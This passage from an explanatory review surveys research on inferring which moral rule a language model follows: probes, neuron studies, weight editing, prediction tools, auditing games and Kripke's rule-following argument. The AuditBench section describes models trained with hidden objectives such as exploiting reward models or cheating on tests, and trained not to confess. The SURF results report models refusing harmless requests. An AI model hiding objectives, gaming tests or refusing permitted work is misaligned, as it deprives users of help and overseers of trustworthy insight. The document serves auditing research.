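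Shi takes this as evidence against a general push toward "acceptable", which should have changed answers under both framings. But the model may have been more confident about the consequence questions, an explanation Shi also mentions. There were also only three changes, and if they fell at random among the twenty questions, all three would have the same framing about one time in five.

The probes did much worse on new wording. Shi wrote 32 new questions and compared the framing probe with classifiers that see only the text.

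| Method | Original question templates | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Framing probe | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Hand-written keyword search | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| Classifier trained on single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Classifier trained on word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |

*Share of questions whose framing each method identified correctly.*

The probe got 19 of the 32 right, and random guessing would do at least as well about 19 percent of the time. The keyword search got 24 right. In another test, Shi left out each source of scenarios in turn, trained the probe on the others, and tested it on the one left out. The probe scored at least 0.90 on three sources but 0.517 on the fourth, where both kinds of question began with "Given that". It had apparently relied heavily on how the questions opened.

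Shi found no correlation between the framing direction and the style of reasoning the model chose when the question was neutral. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to framing, not that they have adopted a moral theory.

### Counting ethics neurons

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons were active on 54 moral prompts. They used Transluce, a platform that lists active neurons with an AI-written description of each. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description matched a fixed list of terms. About 5 percent of the listed neurons qualified, whether the prompt was a trolley problem, a policy question or a role-play.

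The highest-ranked ethics neuron was typically third on the list for trolley problems and ninth for the other prompts. Many prominent neurons and groups of neurons had descriptions that echoed the story's setting. The researchers suggest that incidental wording may activate features associated with the setting, which then influence the verdict.

Dasdan and colleagues did not manipulate any neurons, so the study can't test that hypothesis. They also warn against reading much into the 5 percent, because moral reasoning could be spread over neurons whose descriptions never mention ethics, and a highly active ethics neuron may have no effect on the answer. Of the 31 trolley responses, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended against it and 11 gave no definite recommendation. The study collected only one response per prompt, so the responses could not reveal a stable rule either.

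Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) did intervene in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, giving two models posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong, with or without a remark that the user thought so. The remark lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy, measured against the forum's verdicts, from 72.3 to 62.5 percent. It affected a Gemma model less, and the researchers found that only 4 of 500 Gemma responses acknowledged the remark.

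To find where the remark influences the model, the researchers copied activations between runs with and without it, keeping the text of the response fixed. Copying the activations at the final question and at "filler" tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation, removed 16.2 percent of the difference in Gemma's word probabilities and 19.3 percent of the difference in DeepSeek's. Copying the same number of randomly chosen tokens had much less effect. The remark therefore affects the output partly through tokens where someone reading the model's reasoning would see no sign of it. This result would support adding "side with the user" to the list of candidate rules, although the source of more than 80 percent of the difference has not been located.

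### Editing a priority in the weights

If researchers can find the part of a network that sets a priority, they should be able to edit it and predict exactly which verdicts will change. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, tried this on small models built for the purpose. Each model chose between two workshops. The organizers might have promised to run one, and the other might help more people.

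In the main experiment, a small text reader works out how many people $n$ each workshop helps and what type of commitment $p$ the organizers made. A final step then gives each workshop the score

$$\text{score}=n+w_p$$

and picks the higher one. The weight $w_p$ is zero without a promise. After training on verdicts that always favored the stronger commitment, it was about 12 for an ordinary promise and 24 for a formal pledge. An investigator can therefore read off something the training verdicts did not settle. The model has not learned an absolute ban on breaking promises, because by this formula it would break an ordinary one to help 13 more people.

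Ji lowered the two weights to 2.5 and 4.5. An ordinary promise should then give way when the other workshop helps at least three more people, and a formal pledge when it helps at least five more. For comparison, Ji also tried a shortcut that made the model always choose the workshop that helps more people.

| | Ordinary promise kept for a gap of 1–2 people | Ordinary promise broken for a gap of 3–6 | Formal pledge kept for a gap of 1–4 | Formal pledge broken for a gap of 5–6 |
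|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 91.7% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Both weights edited | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Shortcut | 0% | 100% | 16.7% | 83.3% |

*A case counts only if the model made the same choice with the workshops in either order.*

The edit and the shortcut look identical when the gap is large. Only when the gap is small is it visible that the shortcut discarded the promise altogether. In an earlier experiment with 12 simpler models, a similar shortcut made the models choose the larger group in every conflict without harming their answers to factual questions, a result that could easily be mistaken for a successful change of priorities. The edit's remaining failures on formal pledges occurred when the reader misread the number of people, sometimes because it mistook a room number for the count.

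This is about as close as research has come to reading a moral priority directly, but it worked because Ji designed the model around an explicit formula. In a pilot without one, Ji trained a small transformer on a color game whose invented rule was to answer "neutral" whenever the word "zentrium" appears. The pilot failed because none of the 12 training runs reached 90 percent accuracy, which Ji had set as the minimum for a meaningful test.

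One model's outputs show why that minimum matters. Before an edit meant to remove the rule, the model answered "neutral" to a prompt with the marker and also to one without it, so it had never learned the rule properly. After the edit, it answered "red" to the prompt with the marker, as if the edit had worked. Ji also trained a classifier to tell from a summary of the weights which of two marker rules a model had been taught. It was right 45.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Since the models had learned their rules so poorly, this result is only weak evidence about whether a well-learned rule would be readable.

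### Do the tools help predict behavior?

Researchers can test an explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. The most extensive test of this kind uses CHIVE, the prompt-editing software from *Would this change your answer?*. CHIVE first runs a model on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and has a language model flag unexpected behavior. An AI agent then tests edits to the prompt, collecting 30 responses for each edit, and proposes a cause. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

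In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code containing this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma mistakenly treated `max` as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. Names such as `upper` and `lower` also triggered it, while `multiplier` and `offset` did not. Gemma had relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic. A model that forbids whatever a story calls a "lie" would make a similar mistake.

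The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15. A predictor, which was another language model, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

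- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation in ordinary words.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the active features with their labels.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
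| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

*Probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5.*

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B in place of Gemma.

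The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. This raised its accuracy on false claims from 74 to 81 percent but lowered it on true claims from 73 to 63 percent. In one earlier run, Gemma had filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", when the user hadn't named a channel. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly inferred that Gemma had come up with the name itself. The name was a default value elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that value eliminated the behavior.

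The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but a judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Choosing between R1 and R2 requires this causal information. When a model judges the host's remark about the cake, a tool may report "deception", "politeness" and "baking", all of which are in the story, without showing which of these concepts the verdict depends on.

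The test excluded steering and patching, because intervening on the model is close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict. The results are therefore not evidence against those methods. The researchers also included only behavior that a clean edit to the prompt could explain, and anyone who can make that edit doesn't need a tool. They argue that failure on these cases is still a bad sign for harder ones, where nobody can check the tool's output.

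### Training a model to predict its own responses

The researchers also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed two Qwen models their own earlier responses and trained them to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would have changed their behavior. They then tested the models on a kind of question that was absent from the training: whether removing a hint from the prompt would have changed the answer. The rates of correct and mistaken "yes" answers imply the following accuracies, with 50 percent for guessing:

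| Model | Kind of hint | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | The user's opinion of a forum post | 50% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | A suggested answer to an exam question | 50% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | The user's opinion of a forum post | 50% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | A suggested answer to an exam question | 59% | 72% |

Before training, the small model answered "yes" almost every time, and the large one hardly ever answered "yes" about forum posts. The large model still answered "yes" too rarely after training, so its accuracy understates how well it could rank the cases. On new claims from CHIVE, both models came close to Opus 4.8, which was given the same conversations as an outside observer.

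The training probably improved predictions by teaching the models how a particular model tends to behave, which does not require self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other as well as about themselves, each model predicted the other's behavior about as well as the other predicted its own. The predictions are still useful to an investigator who wants quick guesses about which edits to try.

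Training models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they often contained specific, confident, but false claims about edits.

### Why implanted behaviors are easier to find

The same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games, in which researchers secretly train a model to have an unusual behavior and investigators try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective of exploiting reward models.

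Human teams can't play the same auditing game twice, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the AuditBench models repeatedly with different tools. The agent had ten guesses per run, as in the test of the introspection adapter. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool, which didn't use the model's internal representations. That tool generated many fragments of raw text, had the model continue them without chat formatting, and showed the agent the results.

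Tools that use the model's internals helped only with some models. The models that were easiest to investigate had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. For these models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. The agent identified one such model's skepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which listed features about AI governance and led the agent to ask about policy. Two of the text-only tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

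For models that had learned from example conversations, the internal tools made almost no difference on average. For models given the stronger training against confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Steering models toward honesty was harmful overall because they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. The agent also failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder listed features about the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

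The CHIVE paper attributes the contrast to what the tools have to find. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that are out of place in the conversation. If a model has a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behavior is usually something in the prompt, so the tool would have to reveal how the model uses it.

Finding out which norm a model inferred is more like the second task than the first. A story about a lie contains falsehood, belief and harm, so detecting them is expected under any of the rival rules. A model that learned from verdicts is also more like the AuditBench models trained on example conversations than those trained on documents. The tools may do better when the rule involves something outside the case, such as a grader that the prompt never mentions.

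Developers are increasingly interested in cases of that kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change in Google DeepMind's team. One of Lindsey's reasons is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its outputs may reveal less.

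Anthropic's monitors for its deployed models already use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey considers these tools too unreliable to be the main safeguard. They can alert an investigator to an unexpressed thought, such as the model's suspicion that case C is a test. To learn whether that suspicion changed the verdict, the investigator still has to suppress it by steering, or change what the model believes about the test, and then ask about case C again.

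## What if the model learned no single rule?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a model follows one rule, with occasional exceptions. But a network can give the right verdicts in training without learning any general rule. An investigator who compares only R1 (no false statements), R2 (no causing false beliefs) and R3 (no causing harm) will still find that one of them fits best.

### Four alternatives

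A model might apply different rules in different contexts, weigh several considerations against each other, compare new cases with memorized ones, or react to a surface feature of the prompt. Each produces a different pattern of verdicts.

| How the model reaches verdicts | Pattern | Example: the host's remark about the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Different rules in different contexts | One rule fits almost perfectly within each context, but none fits overall | Allowed at home (R1), forbidden when a caterer says it to a client (R2) |
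| Weighted mixture | The rate of "forbid" changes gradually as a feature gets stronger | Forbidden more often the more the guest relies on the false belief |
| Similarity to remembered cases | Verdicts depend on resemblance to training cases, even in irrelevant details | Forbidden if the guest has come to buy a car |
| Surface trigger | The verdict depends on a word or format, whatever the content | Forbidden whenever the question begins "Is it wrong to" |

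A model could also switch between whole rules from run to run. Suppose it follows R2 in 70 percent of runs and R1 in the other 30. It will forbid the host's remark 70 percent of the time and the late man's "thousand years" 30 percent of the time. Those rates will be the same in every story where the two rules disagree in the same way, whereas the rates of a model that weighs features will vary from story to story.

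A simple formula for case memory is

$$P(\text{forbid}\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}s(x,x_i)}{\sum_{i}s(x,x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ are the remembered cases, $F$ is the set of those labeled "forbid", and $s$ is similarity. If the host's remark has a similarity of 0.6 to the seller's lie about the brakes and 0.2 to the guide's truth about the museum, and the model remembers nothing else, it forbids the remark 75 percent of the time. Moving the conversation to a museum would lower that figure, although R1, R2 and R3 have nothing to do with museums.

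### How training data creates triggers

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for surface triggers. Developers assemble the data for post-training, which is all training after pretraining, from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behavior. The prompts in a chunk also share incidental features, such as a phrasing or a format, and the model may learn to produce the behavior whenever it sees those features. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about accidentally locking a child in a room as a riddle about a donkey.

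Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF to find such failures. It starts with a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features, such as "asks for a yes or no answer", from a long list. The tested model responds, and a judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Features in the highest-scoring prompts get more weight in the next round.

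| Model | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request | Writes unneeded code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 100% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 13% | 100% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% | 47% |

*Share of the 75 prompts from each search that produced the failure.*

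These percentages show how easily the search found failures, so they are weak evidence of how often users encounter them. Murray and colleagues reworded the best prompts from nine of the searches 20 times each and collected 100 responses to every version. The failure rates fell only slightly and mostly stayed in the tens of percent, so the failures did not depend on one exact wording. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts reduced the failures in Claude models much more than rewording did.

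Researchers can know that a trigger exists without being able to identify it. Haiku answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 runs, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" It also always answered no to "Is it accurate that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it valid that 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the wording.

Tracing a trigger to its source requires the training data, so they used Tülu 3, whose developer, Ai2, has published all of its data. Their second tool, TURF, has a language model list ten features of every prompt and ten of every response in the data. Given a faulty response, TURF identifies what makes it faulty, finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the data, and counts which prompt features came with them. Tülu 3 tended to write code when someone asked an ordinary question in formal language. For this failure, the prompt feature "highly formal and elaborate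 vocabulary" came with 831 of the 1,000 response features. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses are in one coding dataset.

Such a count shows only a correlation, but Murray and colleagues tested the cause of another failure by retraining the model. About 250 training examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims about inventions, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The examples fit both "reject false claims" and "reject questions about when someone invented something". Models retrained without some of these examples, or with added true claims that were answered normally, rejected fewer true claims. Every version rejected false claims more than 90 percent of the time, so a test with only false claims would have shown little difference between them.

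Another failure looks more like case memory. The training data contained several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and Tülu 3 then refused a range of harmless questions about that phone. A keyword trigger would explain this equally well. An investigator could tell the two apart by asking for the same details about a different phone. The model should refuse some of these requests if it relies on case memory, but none if it reacts to the keyword.

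Tülu 3 also learned to end its answers to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that follows 93 percent of such problems in its training data. When Murray and colleagues changed the proportion of training examples with the phrase, the proportion of the model's answers with it changed too. A model may similarly copy a disagreement among labelers. If they forbid the host's remark 70 percent of the time, the model could learn to forbid it in about 70 percent of runs without learning a single rule.

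Later training doesn't reliably remove a model's habits. Reinforcement learning strengthened some of Tülu 3's habits and weakened others, but left most of them in place. The habits appeared in all three sizes of the model.

### Duties for equal groups, outcomes for unequal ones

The trolley study *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* seems to show models switching between moral theories. Its method, MoralLens, uses 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. A judge model sorted the models' reasons into 16 types, eight about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and eight about duties, such as treating everyone equally. The share of outcome-based reasons minus the share of duty-based ones gives a score from −1 to 1.

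Every model tended to cite duties when the groups were equal in size and outcomes when they were unequal, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. One rule with a tiebreaker, "save the larger group, and if they are equal, treat people equally", would produce this pattern, because counting lives can't settle a choice between equal groups and a model has to cite something else.

A model that follows this rule always saves the larger group, so its decisions can test the rule. On a scale where 0 means always saving the single person and 1 always saving the larger group, Qwen 3 32B scored 1.00 when it reasoned at length. The reasons it gave across all the dilemmas were split almost evenly between duties and outcomes, but one rule accounts for its choices between unequal groups. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.58, so the rule describes its choices poorly.

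The type of reason models gave also depended on when they gave it. When models decided first and explained afterwards, the average score for their reasons rose from 0.05 to 0.23, meaning they cited outcomes more, but their score for saving the larger group fell from 0.79 to 0.64. A shift from duties to outcomes in a model's reasons is therefore weak evidence that its rule has changed.

### How much does one rule explain?

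A rule that predicts 80 percent of a model's verdicts might be nearly as good as any description could be, or it might miss something important. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a way to tell. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{e_{\text{guess}}-e_{\text{rule}}}{e_{\text{guess}}-e_{\text{best}}}$$

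Here $e$ is the error rate of guessing, of the rule, or of the best possible predictor that uses the same information. Suppose guessing is wrong on 50 percent of cases, the rule on 20 percent and the best predictor on 10 percent. The rule removes 30 of the 40 percentage points of error that the best predictor removes, so its completeness is 75 percent.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the best possible error with a lookup table, which predicts the typical past response to each case. This needs many responses per case, which are easy to collect from a language model. They applied the measure to theories of human behavior. In one dataset, students priced 50 lotteries. Prospect theory, which allows people to misjudge probabilities, reduced the average squared error from a naive benchmark's 103.8 to 67.4. The lookup table's error was 65.6, so prospect theory was 95 percent complete. The best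 theory of how people make up "random" coin flips was only 24 percent complete.

The completeness figure depends on which cases are used. A model of how people play unfamiliar games was 67 or 68 percent complete on two sets of games, but 97 percent complete on games where one move was much better than the others against a random opponent.

For the same reason, a rule can have high completeness on ordinary cases and fail on contested ones. Suppose a model follows R2 but departs from it 10 percent of the time, and an investigator believes it follows R1. The test has 950 ordinary cases, where R1 and R2 agree, and 50 contested cases, where they disagree.

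| Cases | Error of R1 | Best possible error | Completeness of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 50 contested | 90% | 10% | −100% |
| All 1,000 | 14% | 10% | 90% |

R1 has an overall completeness of 90 percent, even though it is the wrong rule and does worse than guessing on every kind of case that could show it is wrong. An investigator should therefore calculate completeness separately for contested cases.

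The best predictor also depends on what information it gets. Murray and colleagues list how often Haiku says no to 60 versions of the question about 2+5, and the average is about 65 percent. A predictor that isn't given the wording does best by always predicting "no", which is wrong 35 percent of the time. Compared with that predictor, the rule "Haiku always says no" is 100 percent complete. A predictor given the wording could reduce the error to about 3 percent, which would make the same rule only 33 percent complete. If the lookup table leaves out the feature that triggers a verdict, the trigger's effect looks like noise.

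A rule can also have high completeness simply because it is flexible. An investigator can keep adding clauses, such as "R2 at work, R1 at home, R3 on the phone", until the rule fits. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness alongside restrictiveness, which measures how badly a theory fits made-up behavior. If a theory could fit almost any behavior, its fit to the real data is weak evidence for it.

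In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) took each theory's parameters from earlier research instead of fitting them to the new data. On data about how much people value individual lotteries, prospect theory kept 66 percent of the completeness it had when fitted, while a rival theory called disappointment aversion kept 3 percent. An investigator who suspects "R2 at work, R1 at home" can similarly write the rule down first, then test it on new stories in both settings.

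### Plus and quus

A more radical possibility is that there is never a fact about which rule anyone follows. The philosopher Saul Kripke drew this argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work in 1982. Imagine a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. They answer 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

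If so, they should have answered 5. All their past answers fit both functions, much as Goodman's emeralds were both green and grue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the skeptic grants them perfect memory and asks what fact about their behavior or mind made it true that they meant plus, not how anyone could know it. Replying that they learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together doesn't help, because by "count" they might have meant "quount", which gives a different result for large heaps. The same problem arises for a policy that developers write out in words.

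The most discussed reply, the dispositional one, is that to mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three difficulties with it. One is that people's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add, and a quus-like function could differ from addition only for those numbers. Another is that a disposition is a fact about what someone will say, whereas a rule settles what they ought to say.

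The remaining difficulty is how to account for errors. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If dispositions determine the rule, Smith is correctly computing a different function, but most people would say that Smith is trying to add and getting it wrong.

The philosopher Jared Warren replies that only stable dispositions in normal conditions count, such as being sober and rested. The entry objects that these conditions may ensure that someone answers with the sum, but they don't ensure that the sum is correct given what the person means. They would do so only if the definition of "normal" already assumed that the person means plus. David Lewis argued instead that addition is a more natural thing to mean, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". The same reasoning would also count against "R2 at work, R1 at home". But Paul Boghossian sees no obvious sense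 of "natural" that covers both mathematical functions and the properties of physical things.

### What the argument means for a language model

An investigator can still find out what a model will do despite Kripke's argument. Quus is a context-bound rule, and anyone can test for it by asking the model for 68 + 57. The skeptic can move the threshold beyond the tested numbers, but a language model accepts only prompts of limited length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. Nobody could test them all, but there is a fact about what the model would do with each one, because its parameters and settings fix the probability of every response.

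Looking inside the model can reveal some of those facts without running the cases. An investigator could use the weights in Ji's small workshop model to calculate how many more people a workshop must help before the model breaks a promise. Nobody has found such a formula for a moral rule in an ordinary language model. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) draws a more modest lesson from Kripke, that correct behavior close to the training data doesn't by itself justify expecting correct behavior far from it.

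The problem of error is harder to avoid. If a model forbids the host's remark in nine runs out of ten, it may be following R2 with occasional mistakes, or following a more complicated rule that includes the exceptions. Both descriptions fit the same dispositions. Examining the network's internals doesn't settle which is right, because a machine can malfunction, and its workings alone don't determine which outputs are malfunctions. Kripke rejected the idea that a person means plus because they embody an adding machine. Developers can still choose R2 as the standard and measure how often the model departs from it, as long as they don't assume that the model has the same standard.

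Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine can follow a rule. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a machine can only match patterns, because following a rule requires belonging to a practice in which others can correct you. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) considers artificial agents that learned to communicate with consistent signals. It concludes that the structural facts are the same whether we say these agents follow a rule or merely act in accordance with one, and that the choice between the two descriptions depends on one's philosophical commitments. An investigator who wants to predict verdicts needs only the structural facts.

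In its answer about 5 + 8, Haiku calls the sum incorrect and then gives the same sum as the correct answer. Both statements come from Haiku's dispositions, and the investigator decides which one counts as the mistake. The answer therefore doesn't show that a model can have a standard of its own, even if it is natural to read the second statement as what Haiku really accepts and the first as a slip.
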